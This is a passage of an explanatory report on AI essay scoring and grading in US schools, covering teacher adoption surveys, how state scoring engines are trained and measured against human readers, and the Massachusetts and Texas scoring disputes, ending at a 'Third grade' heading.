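# AI grading and student scoring in US schools: accuracy, fairness and vendor contracts

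## AI scoring in US schools: who uses it and who decides

US public schools use AI to score essays on state tests, grade classroom writing, and estimate which students are likely to fail or drop out. Teachers also use it to plan lessons and write to families. Some of this software descends from 1960s programs, and some reached schools only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. News reports tend to call all of it "AI grading", which makes it hard for parents to know who chose the software or who could correct a mistake.

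A constructed response is a test answer that the student writes rather than selects from options, such as a two-line explanation of a science result or a full essay. A rubric is the written criteria and point scale used to score it. A rubric for an argumentative essay might offer up to four points for organization and evidence and up to two for spelling and grammar, with a sentence or two on what earns each point. A machine's accuracy means how closely its scores match those of human readers, and two trained readers using the same rubric will still disagree about some essays.

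### Three kinds of scoring

State tests rely on software called automated scoring engines. Trained readers score a sample of student answers to a set of questions by hand. The software finds statistical patterns that link features of the writing to the readers' scores, and the testing company applies those patterns to everyone else's answers to the same questions. The result becomes part of a student's test score. States use test scores to rate schools, some require students to pass a test to graduate from high school, and districts use the scores to place students in advanced or remedial courses.

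The effect of an engine's scoring errors depends on whether they are random or consistent. If the engine scores some students a point too high and others a point too low at random, the errors mostly cancel across a school of several hundred students, and the school's rating barely changes. But a student who should have just passed still fails if scored a point too low. If the engine consistently scores one kind of writing slightly low, the errors don't cancel, and a school with many students who write that way gets a lower rating as well.

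Classroom grading with a large language model, the kind of general text-generating AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, works differently because a teacher can use it without first training it on the task. The teacher supplies the rubric and the student's work, perhaps with a few graded examples, and gets back a score and comments. Alex Rainey, who teaches fourth grade in Chico, California, told the news site CalMatters in 2024 that she uploaded a rubric and samples of her own feedback, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 assess grammar and sentence structure in assignments about animal defense mechanisms. She judged creativity herself.

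Some of these scores end up on report cards, while others are used only as comments on a draft. One wrong grade on one assignment does little harm, and the teacher can reverse it the same afternoon. But usually only the teacher can catch the error, and the teacher is using the tool to spend less time on each paper.

Predictive models, which schools call early warning systems, estimate each student's chance of a bad outcome, such as not graduating, rather than scoring student work. They base the estimate on records such as attendance, course grades, test results and discipline. Staff use the estimates to decide who gets a counselor's call, a tutor or a place in a support program. A student the model misses may lose that help without learning that a list existed. A wrongly flagged student takes a place that someone else needed, and adults who have seen the label may expect less of that student.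 A second reader can check an essay's score the next day, but schools must wait years to check a graduation forecast, and by then their help may have changed the outcome.

### From punched cards to chatbots

Ellis Page, a former high school English teacher then at the University of Connecticut, argued in 1966 that computers would soon grade essays, and built a program called Project Essay Grade to show it. Computers of the time couldn't analyze an essay's meaning, so the program measured features such as length and the number of commas, prepositions and uncommon words. A regression then weighted these features to best reproduce the average score of several human judges. Page called the features "proxes" because they approximated the intrinsic qualities, or "trins", that a reader cares about. The program agreed with the judges about as well as they agreed with one another, but someone had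 to type every essay into the computer, so schools had little use for it until students began to write on computers.

In 1999 the Educational Testing Service began to use its own engine, e-rater, alongside a human reader to score essays on the GMAT, the business school entrance exam. State tests adopted automated scoring as they moved online. New Jersey paired one human with one machine on each piece of writing from around 2016, but by 2025 the machine alone scored about 90% of student essays. All of these engines needed hand-scored answers and a company to build the engine, so the decision to use one stayed with large institutions. ChatGPT removed both requirements in November 2022, and by 2024 Rainey was grading with a model that cost $20 a month.

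### Who decides

Federal law requires every state to test reading and mathematics each year in grades 3 through 8 and once in high school, but lets each state choose its test. The state education agency, which runs statewide tests and sets rules for districts, chooses the test and hires a vendor. According to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, New Jersey's current contract gives Cambium Assessment $58.7 million over two years. Cambium's proposal names another company, Measurement Incorporated, to supply the people who score the answers that Cambium's engine flags.

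State officials and a contractor decide between them how much of a child's writing a machine scores. Districts and teachers can object, but they are not parties to the agreement. Steve Beatty, president of New Jersey's largest teachers union, wants trained educators to do the scoring and a person to recheck the writing of any student who fails, but the union has no vote on either.

School districts make most other purchases. There are about 13,000 districts, and each is a local public body that runs a group of schools. A superintendent manages the district, and a board approves its budget and contracts. Districts usually buy the classroom software and early warning systems that schools use, and the Los Angeles district bought a chatbot from AllHere, a company that later filed for bankruptcy. Districts vary a great deal in how carefully they vet products before buying them. *Schools Spend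 Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026) describes how Sumner County, a Tennessee district, tried an AI reading tool for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, before going on with the product. Carol Birks, the superintendent in Allentown, Pennsylvania, told Sequeira that the whole burden of such decisions falls on the individual district and that state guidance on vetting would help. The US Department of Education has offered little guidance on vetting.

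School technology leaders are more likely to favor state guidance on AI than state requirements. The Consortium for School Networking (CoSN), an association of these leaders, surveyed 607 of them between January and March 2026. In CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), 69% favored non-binding state guidance on AI tools for teaching, while no more than 18% wanted formal state requirements on any AI topic, including student safety and data privacy. One reason was that respondents feared states would issue mandates without funding them.

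Teachers then make many choices of their own. Jen Roberts, an English teacher in San Diego, grades with Writable, which runs on OpenAI's technology. Her district's teachers got it through a contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt for English language learners. She told CalMatters that a high school English teacher in her district has about 180 students and needs five to ten minutes per paper, or 15 to 30 hours for one assignment. That workload explains much of the appeal of AI grading, and with it Roberts returns work in a day or two instead of two to three weeks. Teachers can also buy AI tools themselves, and a purchase like Rainey's $20 subscription to GPT-4 does not have to appear in a district's contracts. Some districts have begun to restrict the use of such tools. Chicago started blocking unapproved outside AI products on its network in December 2025.

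Sometimes a vendor makes the decision by updating its product. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, found that 24% of teachers had seen AI added automatically to an education tool they already used. In those cases the district may have reviewed and approved the tool before it included AI.

### How many teachers and districts use AI

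Teachers' use of AI rose steeply between 2023 and 2025. RAND's *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*, a fall 2023 survey of 1,020 teachers, found that 18% used AI for teaching. A larger RAND survey found that a quarter of English, mathematics and science teachers used it during the 2023–24 school year, and by spring 2025 the share in those subjects was 53%, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). Polls by the trade newspaper Education Week put teachers' use at 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025, according to Langreo (2026) in *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why*.

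Growth in the number of users seems to have slowed since. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a poll of over 2,000 public school teachers for the Walton Family Foundation, found that 60% had used an AI tool for work in the 2024–25 school year. A year later, Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) found that 62% had ever done so. The two polls used different panels and wordings, and the Ipsos margin of error is five points, so comparing them rules out another doubling but little else.

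Grading is where the surveys part ways.

| Survey | When | Teachers | Used AI for work | Used AI to grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | April–May 2026 | 545, preschool to grade 12 | 62% | 15% of users, or about 9% of all teachers |
| Laird and colleagues | June–August 2025 | 806, grades 6–12 | 85% | 45% |
| Gallup | April 2025 | over 2,000, K–12 | 60% | 16%, at least monthly |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what each pollster counted. Laird and colleagues left out elementary teachers, counted any use during the school year, and asked about "grading tools", which could include software that marks quizzes. Gallup counted only teachers who grade with AI at least once a month. Ipsos asked only teachers who had already said they used AI, and listed "grading or providing written feedback on student work" as one item among other tasks. The lower figures are a better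 guide to how many teachers regularly grade with AI. Even 16% of the roughly three million US public school teachers would be close to half a million people.

Far more teachers use AI to prepare for class than to grade. Among the 339 AI users in the Ipsos sample, 69% had used it to make study guides, quizzes or other classroom materials, 52% to plan lessons or units, and 41% to communicate with parents or write reports. Gallup found a similar pattern, with 37% of all teachers using AI at least monthly to prepare to teach, 33% to make worksheets, and 12% to analyze student data.

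Many of these teachers use AI tools that their school did not supply. In the Ipsos poll, 62% of teachers had used AI, but only 44% said their school provided AI software, so at least 18% had used AI without knowing of any that their school offered.

There is less data on districts. CoSN found that 53% of its respondents' districts had an initiative to give teachers a general AI suite such as Gemini or Copilot, and 41% had one for AI teaching platforms. Only 12% had no AI initiative. The respondents were technology leaders who chose to answer an emailed survey, so the figures may overstate how far the average district has gone in adopting AI. CoSN's list of initiatives does not include grading or predicting student outcomes, so the survey does not show how many districts score students with AI.

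In CoSN's survey, 79% of districts had guidelines on AI, up from 57% a year earlier. But *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Malek Ash and Senseman) reports that in a Gallup poll of 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026, only 18% had received any formal guidance on using it. In the same poll, 58% had received no guidance, formal or informal, on using AI for grading and feedback. Both findings can be true, since the most common district guideline is an amended acceptable-use policy, a general document on how people may use school technology, and a teacher could sign one without learning whether a chatbot may grade an essay. Education Week (2025) describes a RAND survey in which 13% of principals in the highest-poverty schools had received guidance on AI, compared with about a quarter in lower-poverty schools.

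### No register of the tools

No national register records which schools use AI to score students, which products they use, or what they pay. State tests are the easiest to trace, because the state signs one large contract and publishes at least some of its terms. Records of district and school use are scattered. When CalMatters asked in 2024, the California Department of Education could not say which schools used AI or how much they paid for it, because the state did not track it. Alix Gallagher of Policy Analysis for California Education, a research center at Stanford University, noted that the state does not track the curriculum or software that districts adopt either.

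Asking individual districts about their grading tools does not always work. Over about a month, CalMatters repeatedly asked Writable and the San Diego district what the grading tool cost, and neither would say. A district may also struggle to list its own software. Instructure, which makes the Canvas learning platform, found that districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools, Sequeira reports. A district's list would also omit subscriptions that teachers buy for themselves.

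## How a state test's essay-scoring engine is built and checked

Cambium Assessment, New Jersey's testing vendor, scores student writing in several states. Its tests reach nearly a third of US students, according to SIIA's *Empowering Educators with Innovative AI-Based Assessment Solutions* (2023), a case study from a software trade association. The fullest public account of its scoring engine comes from Texas. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) gives agreement figures for all 24 constructed-response questions on that state's reading and language arts test. New Jersey's version of the engine may differ in detail, but the steps New Jersey gave bidders in 2024 for training and checking an engine are much the same as those in Texas.

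### Students write and people score

An engine learns from scored examples, so the work starts with a field test, a trial run that doesn't count toward anyone's grade. New Jersey held its field test in October and November 2025, and Government Technology reports that the plan was to train the engine on the scores people gave those answers. The new tests have one essay per student, which the state scores for composition and for conventions such as spelling and grammar. The graduation test used to have two, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJGPA-A Standard Setting Summary and Cut Scores* (2026). With only one essay, a student has no second one to offset a scoring error.

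People then score the field-test answers. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the Massachusetts education department (DESE), describes how its contractor prepares scorers. They need a four-year college degree and some coursework in the subject. For each question, they study the rubric and sample answers, score and discuss a practice set, and then try to score a qualifying set accurately. Anyone who fails twice cannot score that question.

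When people score a Texas essay, two readers score it independently. Each gives 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions. If their scores on either part differ by more than a point, an expert reader's score replaces both and counts double. Otherwise the state adds the two scores, so the final ideas score runs from 0 to 6 and the conventions score from 0 to 4.

The human scores need checking too, because the engine is trained to match them. In its request for quotes from vendors, the New Jersey Department of Education requires supervisors to reread some of each scorer's work every day and to slip in essays with known scores. Two people must read at least 20% of hand-scored answers. Scorers must match each other exactly at least 70% of the time and come within one point at least 90% of the time, and a scorer who still falls short after retraining must leave the project. ACT (2026),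 the college admissions testing company, defines automated scoring as using an algorithm "to emulate hand scoring behavior", so if the people who scored the training essays were all a little harsh on one kind of essay, a well-trained engine will score that kind a little low as well.

### What the model learns from

Cambium trains a separate model for each question and each part of the rubric. In Texas, it used 70% of the human-scored answers to fit the models and 15% to combine them, and kept the remaining 15% out of training to test them. The final models for each essay question used between 2,515 and 8,144 essays.

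Older engines score essays using features that a programmer chose to measure. *NH SAS Machine Scored Items*, a description of Cambium's Autoscore engine for New Hampshire officials, explains that a statistical model relates many such features to human scores, and the resulting equation predicts the score a person would give. This is Ellis Page's 1966 design with many more measurements. The Texas engine still measures spelling, grammar, syntax, paragraphing, text complexity and sentence variety, but it also uses features that represent the answer's meaning.

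A neural network turns each word into a long list of numbers that depends on the words around it, and training adjusts the network until those numbers predict the score. It can learn that two differently worded sentences make the same point, which can't be done by counting features such as commas. But nobody can tell from these numbers why an essay got a 2. Cambium Assessment said in 2022 that it had used neural networks in live scoring for four years, more recently including transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT.

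For each part of the Texas essay rubric, Cambium trains two models, one to predict the first reader's score and one to predict the second's. The agency calls the first model "the classical model". It matched its human reader less often than the second model did on all 16 essay scores (eight essays, two rubric parts each).

Each model gives a probability for every possible score, and the engine combines them. Suppose the first model gives an essay's conventions a 10% chance of a 0, 60% of a 1 and 30% of a 2, while the second gives 10%, 40% and 50%. A total of 2 can come from 0 + 2, 1 + 1 or 2 + 0, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.32. The same calculation gives 0.42 for a total of 3, the highest of the five possible totals, so the student gets 3 out of 4. The score report would show only the 3, even though the other totals have a combined probability of 0.58.

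Michael Yaple, the New Jersey department's spokesperson, told Government Technology that Cambium does not use generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT-type platforms, which can make up false information. That is a fair description of the engine's output. The engine returns a score and writes no text, and a fixed model gives the same essay the same score every time. But a transformer that scores essays is closely related to one that writes them, and it can still give an essay the wrong score.

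### Measuring agreement

The simplest check on the held-out essays is exact agreement, the share of essays that the machine and the human reader scored the same. Some matches happen by chance. If people give 40 out of 100 essays a 1 on a scale of 0 to 2, a machine that gave every essay a 1 would match them 40 times.

Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for luck and also counts a big miss more heavily than a small one. The formula is

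κ = 1 − Σ w·O / Σ w·E, with w = (i − j)²

where i is the human score and j is the machine score. O is the number of essays that got that pair of scores, and E is the number that would have got it if the machine had handed out the same mix of scores at random. The weight w is 0 for a match, 1 for a one-point miss and 4 for a two-point miss. The sums run over every possible pair of scores.

Here are 100 invented essays:

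| | Machine 0 | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human 0** | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| **Human 1** | 5 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| **Human 2** | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

The scores match on 20 + 30 + 20 = 70 essays. The other 30 are all one-point misses, so Σ w·O is 30. E for any cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 100. Chance alone would put 30 × 50 / 100 = 15 essays in the cell for human 0 and machine 1, and 30 × 25 / 100 = 7.5 in the cell for human 0 and machine 2. Two-point misses have a weight of 4, so those 7.5 essays add 30 to Σ w·E. The six cells where the scores differ add up to 15 + 30 + 10 + 10 + 30 + 15 = 110. Kappa is therefore 1 − 30/110, or about 0.73. The machine that gives every essay a 1 would have a kappa of 0.

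An engine can meet a threshold of 0.70 even when 30 essays in 100 get a different score from the human reader's. In this example, 15 of the 30 scores are too high and 15 are too low, and the average score is 1.00 for both human and machine.

Kappa can look even better on longer scales. For the Texas fourth-grade essay, the engine's 0-to-6 ideas score matched the human total on 49% of essays, missed by one point on 40%, and missed by two or more on 11%. Kappa was 0.87, which does not mean that 87% of essays got the right score. Scores on a seven-point scale spread widely, so random pairing would produce many large misses, and the actual misses are small by comparison. Across all eight Texas essays and both rubric parts, kappa ran from 0.81 to 0.92, while exact agreement ran from 49% to 61%. A point on these doubled scales is only half a rubric point, so the misses are milder than the percentages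 suggest.

### The usual pass marks

Most people in the field use rules that come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). Kappa between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human readers. The standardized mean difference, the gap between the average machine and human scores divided by the spread of scores, should be no more than 0.15 in either direction.

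*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains that the standard is 0.70 because 0.70 squared is about a half, so roughly half of the variation in scores comes from the scoring model and the rest is error. That is a modest standard for a test that can affect graduation.

The second rule compares the engine with human readers, so it is lenient where people disagree. On one fourth-grade short answer in Texas, two human readers reached a kappa of only 0.68, so an engine at 0.58 would have met this rule. The actual engine reached 0.74. Texas applies the 0.70 floor only to its combined essay scores.

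An engine that is generally harsh or generous fails the limit on mean differences only if its scores are far enough off on average. With a spread of scores like the one in the table above, an engine that scored 10 of every 100 essays a point too low, and none too high, would pass.

Texas adds a fourth rule, that the rate of exact agreement between engine and human can be at most 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two humans. It credits the figure to a 2015 study by PARCC, a group of states that built shared tests. THE Journal's *Automated Engines Score Essays Like Humans* (2016) reports that the study found engines performed as well as human scorers, and that the study was at first hard for the public to obtain.

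New Jersey's request for quotes sets fixed minimums instead. People must reread 10% of the answers the engine scores, and the engine's scores must match theirs exactly at least 70% of the time and come within a point at least 90% of the time. Otherwise, the vendor must retrain the engine at its own expense. The invented engine in the table would narrowly pass. But 70% may be hard to reach on real essays. In the Texas random sample, two trained people agreed exactly on the 0-to-3 ideas score between 60% and 69% of the time, depending on the grade, so they would have missed New Jersey's 70% minimum in every grade. The two states use different rubrics, though, and New Jersey's may be easier to agree on.

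All 24 Texas questions met the state's criteria on the random sample, which included about 30,000 to 42,000 answers per essay question. The earlier check on held-out answers was much smaller, with as few as 376 essays for one question. One tenth-grade short-answer question failed that check because the engine matched the human score 77% of the time, while two people matched each other 84% of the time. On the larger sample the gap shrank to 4.6 points, just inside the limit. The agency left out answers that either the engine or a person had coded as unscorable, to measure how well the engine reproduces rubric scores.

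The choice of statistic also matters. Casabianca and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service prefer one that measures how well the machine predicts the average score an essay would get from many human readers. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the machine does no better than giving every essay the mean score. On one question they describe, kappa was 0.86 and the mean difference was 0.01, which both pass easily, but their preferred measure was 0.25. That measure has no agreed pass mark, and it requires a sample of essays that two or more people have scored, which costs money.

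### Live answers, and which ones a person reads

In Texas every answer goes through the engine, but fixed rules give some essays a zero regardless of the model's score and without a human reader. These are essays that are blank, have eight words or fewer, are mostly in Spanish, only refuse to answer, repeat the same text over and over, or copy at least 80% of their text from the passage or the question. In spring 2024 the rules gave a zero to about 10% of all essays and nearly 16% of third-grade essays. Most of these were too short or copied, so a human reader would probably have given many of them a zero too.

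Other essays went to people for one of three reasons:

| Why a person scored it | Share of Texas essays, spring 2024 |
|---|---|
| Random check | 9.0% |
| Unusual answer | 3.7% |
| Low engine confidence | 16.5% |
| Total | 29.2% |

An answer counts as unusual if, for example, many of its words never appeared in the training essays, or if it is very short but got more than the minimum score. To measure confidence, Cambium trains another model to predict whether the engine's score will match the final human score. That model should flag essays like the one with a 42% chance of a 3 and a 32% chance of a 2. Cambium sends the lowest-ranked tenth of answers to people. Because the cutoff is a rank, Cambium flags about a tenth of the answers however well the engine scores that question.

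The human readers do not see the engine's score, and theirs replaces it. Cambium retrains each model during the spring on that year's human-scored answers, then rescores everything. Either the old or the new model can flag an essay for low confidence, which is why 16.5% of essays are flagged for that reason and not 10%.

The checks are weakest when the engine scores an essay wrongly but with high confidence. Only the random check, which picks about one essay in ten, will send that essay to a person. Julie Borst of Save Our Schools New Jersey, an advocacy group, worries that students with unusual writing styles will lose points. The vocabulary check would catch an essay full of words the engine had never seen, but not one that uses ordinary words in an unexpected structure. That essay would reach a person only if the engine's confidence was low or the random check picked it.

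Having a person score every essay alongside the machine closes that gap, but it costs more. New Jersey used to do this, and a second person scored the essay when the first two scores were far apart. Massachusetts still does it in grade 10, but in grades 3 to 8 people reread only 10% of essays. For New Jersey's new tests, Cambium's proposal assumed that 25% of responses would go to people, up from about 10% of essays in 2025. Yaple said the system would flag "unusual" or "borderline" ones. Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, a nonprofit consulting firm, told Government Technology he is comfortable with machines scoring about 80% of writing.

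### When the questions are new

Because each question has its own model, new questions require more human scoring. In 2024, people scored all of New Hampshire's elementary and middle school essays, rather than the usual 15% to 25%, for the first time in at least five years. Gibson, in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*, reported for New Hampshire Public Radio that the state had new writing prompts, developed in consultation with its teachers, and that Cambium had not yet trained its engine on them. The state planned to use that year's human scores to train the engine for later years.

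A state that uses a vendor's existing questions can skip that year. When the vendor first pitched automated scoring to New Hampshire, it said the work could begin immediately because it already had models for most of its own writing questions. But those models reflect how other states' students write and how other states' readers apply the rubric. The New Jersey Department of Education told a bidder that a vendor with ready-made models would have to retrain them on New Jersey students (*Responses to Electronic Questions*, 2024). The state wanted each model trained on its own students' answers and its own educators' reading of the rubric, then left unchanged unless scoring drifted or the rubric changed. Texas retrains every spring, which keeps the engine current with how students write that year but makes it harder to keep scoring consistent from one year to the next.

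### Cost, speed and consistency

In Texas, people scored 28% of the roughly 9.7 million written answers from spring 2024. The scoring engine saved them from reading the other 7 million or so, including 2.3 million essays that would each have needed two readers.

Test results were late in New Jersey's first year with Cambium. Schiff and Boczany (2026), in *2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Standard Setting*, told the State Board of Education in July that the delay was due to "extensive hand scoring" of the writing prompts and the need to set passing scores for a new test. They did not say what share of responses people had scored, or whether it was more than the 25% Cambium had assumed. Districts received graduation test results on August 17 and grade-level results on September 18. The state expects to deliver the spring 2027 grade-level results by June 30, almost two months earlier than in past years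 and in time for teachers to use them to plan for September.

Consistency is a reasonable argument for using a scoring engine, because human readers get tired and disagree with each other more than most parents would guess. On the 16 Texas short-answer questions, the engine matched the final human score 87.1% of the time on average, while two human readers matched each other 84.8% of the time. The engine did better on 15 of the 16. The comparison slightly favors the engine, because an expert had already settled some of the disagreements in the final scores. An engine also learns from thousands of essays scored by many people, so one reader's errors mostly average out.

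Because an engine scores consistently, it also repeats its mistakes. A careless human reader affects only the essays they read, but a flaw in a model or the software around it can affect every essay it processes. Such a flaw produced about 1,400 wrong scores in Massachusetts in 2025. The human rereads therefore matter even when average agreement is high. Texas also runs its agreement checks separately by race, sex, family income and English-learner status.

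### What New Jersey has made public

Steve Beatty, the New Jersey union president, wants a person to recheck the writing of anyone who fails. He told Government Technology he was worried that a scoring error might be discovered only after a student had failed. Rechecking would not cost much on the graduation test. About 25% of juniors did not pass in English in spring 2026, so people would have to reread at most a quarter of the essays, and they had already scored some of those. Rechecking would leave in place any errors that helped students, but most parents would probably accept that.

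The state offers less in its request for quotes. It asks the vendor for a way to request rescoring, but only a district's top administrator can sign the request, and the wording covers answers "that are hand-scored". Read literally, this excludes essays scored only by machine.

To find out how accurate the new tests are, John Migueis, who runs the local news site NJ21st, asked the New Jersey Department of Education for technical manuals, standard errors and studies comparing the new scores with the old ones. Migueis (2026) reported in March, in *NJDOE’s Ghost Deliverables*, that the department had replied that neither it nor any contractor made or kept such records. He then filed a broader request. The department replied on June 23 that "standard errors, confidence intervals, reliability data, or similar score-accuracy information" was not available "because it has not yet been calculated"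 (*NJDOE OPRA Request W253184*, 2026).

The timing of that reply makes it less damning. It concerned the adaptive reading and mathematics tests as a whole, and it came less than four weeks after spring testing ended, before the state had released any scores. States normally calculate a test's reliability after students have taken it. But New Jersey had also asked for reliability analyses after each stand-alone field test, and the field test was the previous fall.

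During testing in Texas, Cambium gave the state daily reports on how well its essay-scoring engine and human readers agreed. If New Jersey followed the same practice, its figures existed by June. Migueis had also asked for records showing how the department checks that scores are accurate, and the department refused that part of the request as overbroad. It withheld the field-test analyses as drafts and the technical advisory committee's papers as internal deliberations.

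On August 5 the State Board set the passing score for the graduation test at 450 on a scale of 300 to 650. NJ21st's *New Test, New Rules* (2026) noted that the presentation to the board included no reliability statistics or validity evidence, and that the state still had not released the records the site had requested. The class of 2027 is the first that must meet the new score or qualify another way.

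## Scoring disputes in Massachusetts and Texas

Educators in Massachusetts and Texas have publicly challenged the scores that automated engines gave their students. In Massachusetts, a teacher's complaint led the testing contractor to find a fault and rescore the affected essays. In Texas, districts have asked for people to rescore tens of thousands of tests and have gone to court, and they still disagree with the state about whether the engine is to blame.

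### The Lowell essays

The Massachusetts education commissioner raised the idea of machine scoring with the state board in May 2018, hoping to get results to students, parents and schools sooner, according to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019). By 2025, software scored most essays on the state's annual test, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), which the contractor Cognia runs.

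In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit the essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread the essays. She told Boston.com (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*) that two scores seemed to be off by one and two points. She gave a 6 to a third essay that had been scored 0 out of 7. Essays in grades 3 to 5 can earn four points for developing ideas and three for grammar and other conventions, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education.

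Trained readers often differ by a point, so the first two essays alone would not have suggested a fault. A six-point gap is hard to explain as a difference of judgment. A model trained on thousands of human scores would be unlikely to give a strong essay a zero. More likely, the software around the model failed, for example by recording a zero for an essay the model never received.

The department told Boston.com that a "temporary technical issue" had led to inaccurate scores and that the problem was over by early August. It did not say what the issue was. Cognia investigated, rescored the affected essays and rechecked the score distributions in randomly chosen batches. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%, had wrong scores.

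Reports differ on how many districts had wrong scores. Boston.com, citing the department, reported 145 districts with an average of one or two affected students each, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten apiece. Other reports put the number of districts at 192. Both numbers could be right if 192 was the total and 145 of those districts had only one or two affected essays each, which would leave about 25 for each of the other 47. This explanation is a guess that the department's statement does not confirm.

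### Why the human rereads missed the fault

People reread 10% of the essays the engine scores to check its scoring. If the department picked those essays at random after the fault occurred, about 140 of the 1,400 misscored essays should have been among them. The chance of picking none is practically zero, so chance does not explain why the check missed the errors.

Perhaps the fault occurred after the rereading, when Cognia was processing or transferring scores. Or perhaps readers gave different scores to some of these essays, but the department or Cognia used the rereads only to calculate overall agreement. An error in 0.19% of essays barely changes an average. On the Texas fourth-grade essay, which had a kappa of 0.87, a six-point error in the same share of essays would have lowered kappa by only about 0.01.

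Crocker-Roberge suggested that rereading 10% of essays may not be enough when the stakes are high. Rereading 20% would have shown a person about 280 misscored essays instead of 140, but it would help only if someone followed up on individual mismatches. Having a person read every normal-length essay that the engine scores as zero would be cheaper, and it would have caught the worst of the Lowell errors.

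The state also relies on districts to check preliminary scores and gives them a few days to report problems. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) set that window for August 6 to 11, four working days in the middle of the summer break. Lowell's complaint came about three weeks before the window opened, so the district must have had some scores by then. The error came to light because one teacher reread her students' work in July, when few teachers are at work.

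### Texas switches to machine scoring

Texas's annual test is the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Since the 2022–23 school year, state law has capped multiple-choice questions at 75% of the points, so students write far more. In 2024, they gave about 15.8 million written answers across all subjects, according to *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' ruling in a lawsuit that districts brought over the scoring. The state has 21 days by law to report the results.

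In December 2023 the Texas Education Agency began using Cambium's engine to score students' written answers, with people reading about a quarter of them. The agency estimated that having people read them all would take four to five times as many scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. That is roughly $1.25 to $1.70 for each answer the engine scores.

Zeros on writing questions jumped in the first round of machine scoring in Texas. Agency officials said that many of those students were retaking the test, and later told NBC DFW that a new rubric produced more zeros (*Superintendents question automated grading system*). Either explanation could be right, but Texas had introduced a new test, a new rubric and a new way of scoring within about a year, so nobody could tell from the zeros alone which change had caused them.

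A parent or district that doubts a score can ask for a person to score the answer again. The score can rise but not fall. The state charges $50 per test unless the score rises.

Dallas was one of the first districts to use this process on a large scale. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gives the results for 2024 and 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarizes a Texas Tribune report, gives the Dallas figures for 2026. The original report, Menchaca's *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026), gives the statewide figures for that year.

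| Who asked | Sent for rescoring | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | over 4,600 answers | about 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| Dallas third grade, 2025 | about 450 tests | 85% |
| Dallas, 2026 | over 5,100 tests | 34% |
| All of Texas, to July 2025 | about 21,600 tests | 28% |
| All of Texas, 2026 | 64,489 requests | about 21% |

The first row probably counts something different from the others. Statewide, the agency recorded 2,758 requests in spring 2024, fewer than Dallas alone says it sent. Each reading test has three written answers, so Dallas presumably counted answers while the state counted tests. The apparent improvement from 43% to 35% may therefore mean little.

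### What a higher score on rescoring proves

When a score rises on rescoring, the second reader was more generous than the first scorer. Even an unbiased engine would produce quite a few rises, so only a higher rate would show bias. The invented engine in the kappa example scored 15 essays in 100 too low and 15 too high. If people rescored all 100 under the Texas rules, 15 scores would rise, and the 15 students with too many points would keep them. The public report would list 15% of the scores as too low and none as too high.

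The share of essays whose scores would rise on rescoring would be larger for real Texas essays, because the scale is longer. The engine's score differed from the human total on 39% to 51% of essays, depending on the question and the part of the rubric. If the engine scored too low in half of those cases, between 20% and 30% of essays would rise on rescoring, even if a district picked them at random. The exact share depends on how often the engine scores the same essay too low on both parts of the rubric.

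Districts usually submit only tests with a reasonable chance of a higher score, an official at the agency told Michelle Rinehart, superintendent of the small Alpine district in West Texas. The $50 fee encourages this. A rate of 28% or 35% is therefore about what a sound scoring engine would produce, as is Alpine's 37% on 79 tests. The statewide rate also fell as the number of requests tripled, which tends to happen when districts have already submitted their clearest cases.

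Of the more than 13,300 reading scores that rose in 2026, people had given 42% of the original scores and the engine 58%, according to Menchaca. People score only about a quarter of the answers, so their scores were roughly twice as likely as the engine's to be corrected. Human readers do get the harder cases, and districts may also have submitted more of them, but the figures still count against blaming only the engine.

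State agency figures show that scores changed on less than 0.5% of the written answers on 2026 reading tests. That figure is misleading because districts asked for rescoring on only about 2% of the 3.2 million tests, and the other scores could not change. If people reread every essay, hundreds of thousands of scores would probably rise, and a similar number would fall if the rules allowed scores to be lowered.

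Nearly 90% of the districts that submitted tests in 2026 had at least one score rise. This figure is not very informative, because a district that submits ten tests has about a 90% chance of at least one increase when an average of 21% of scores rise.

### Third grade

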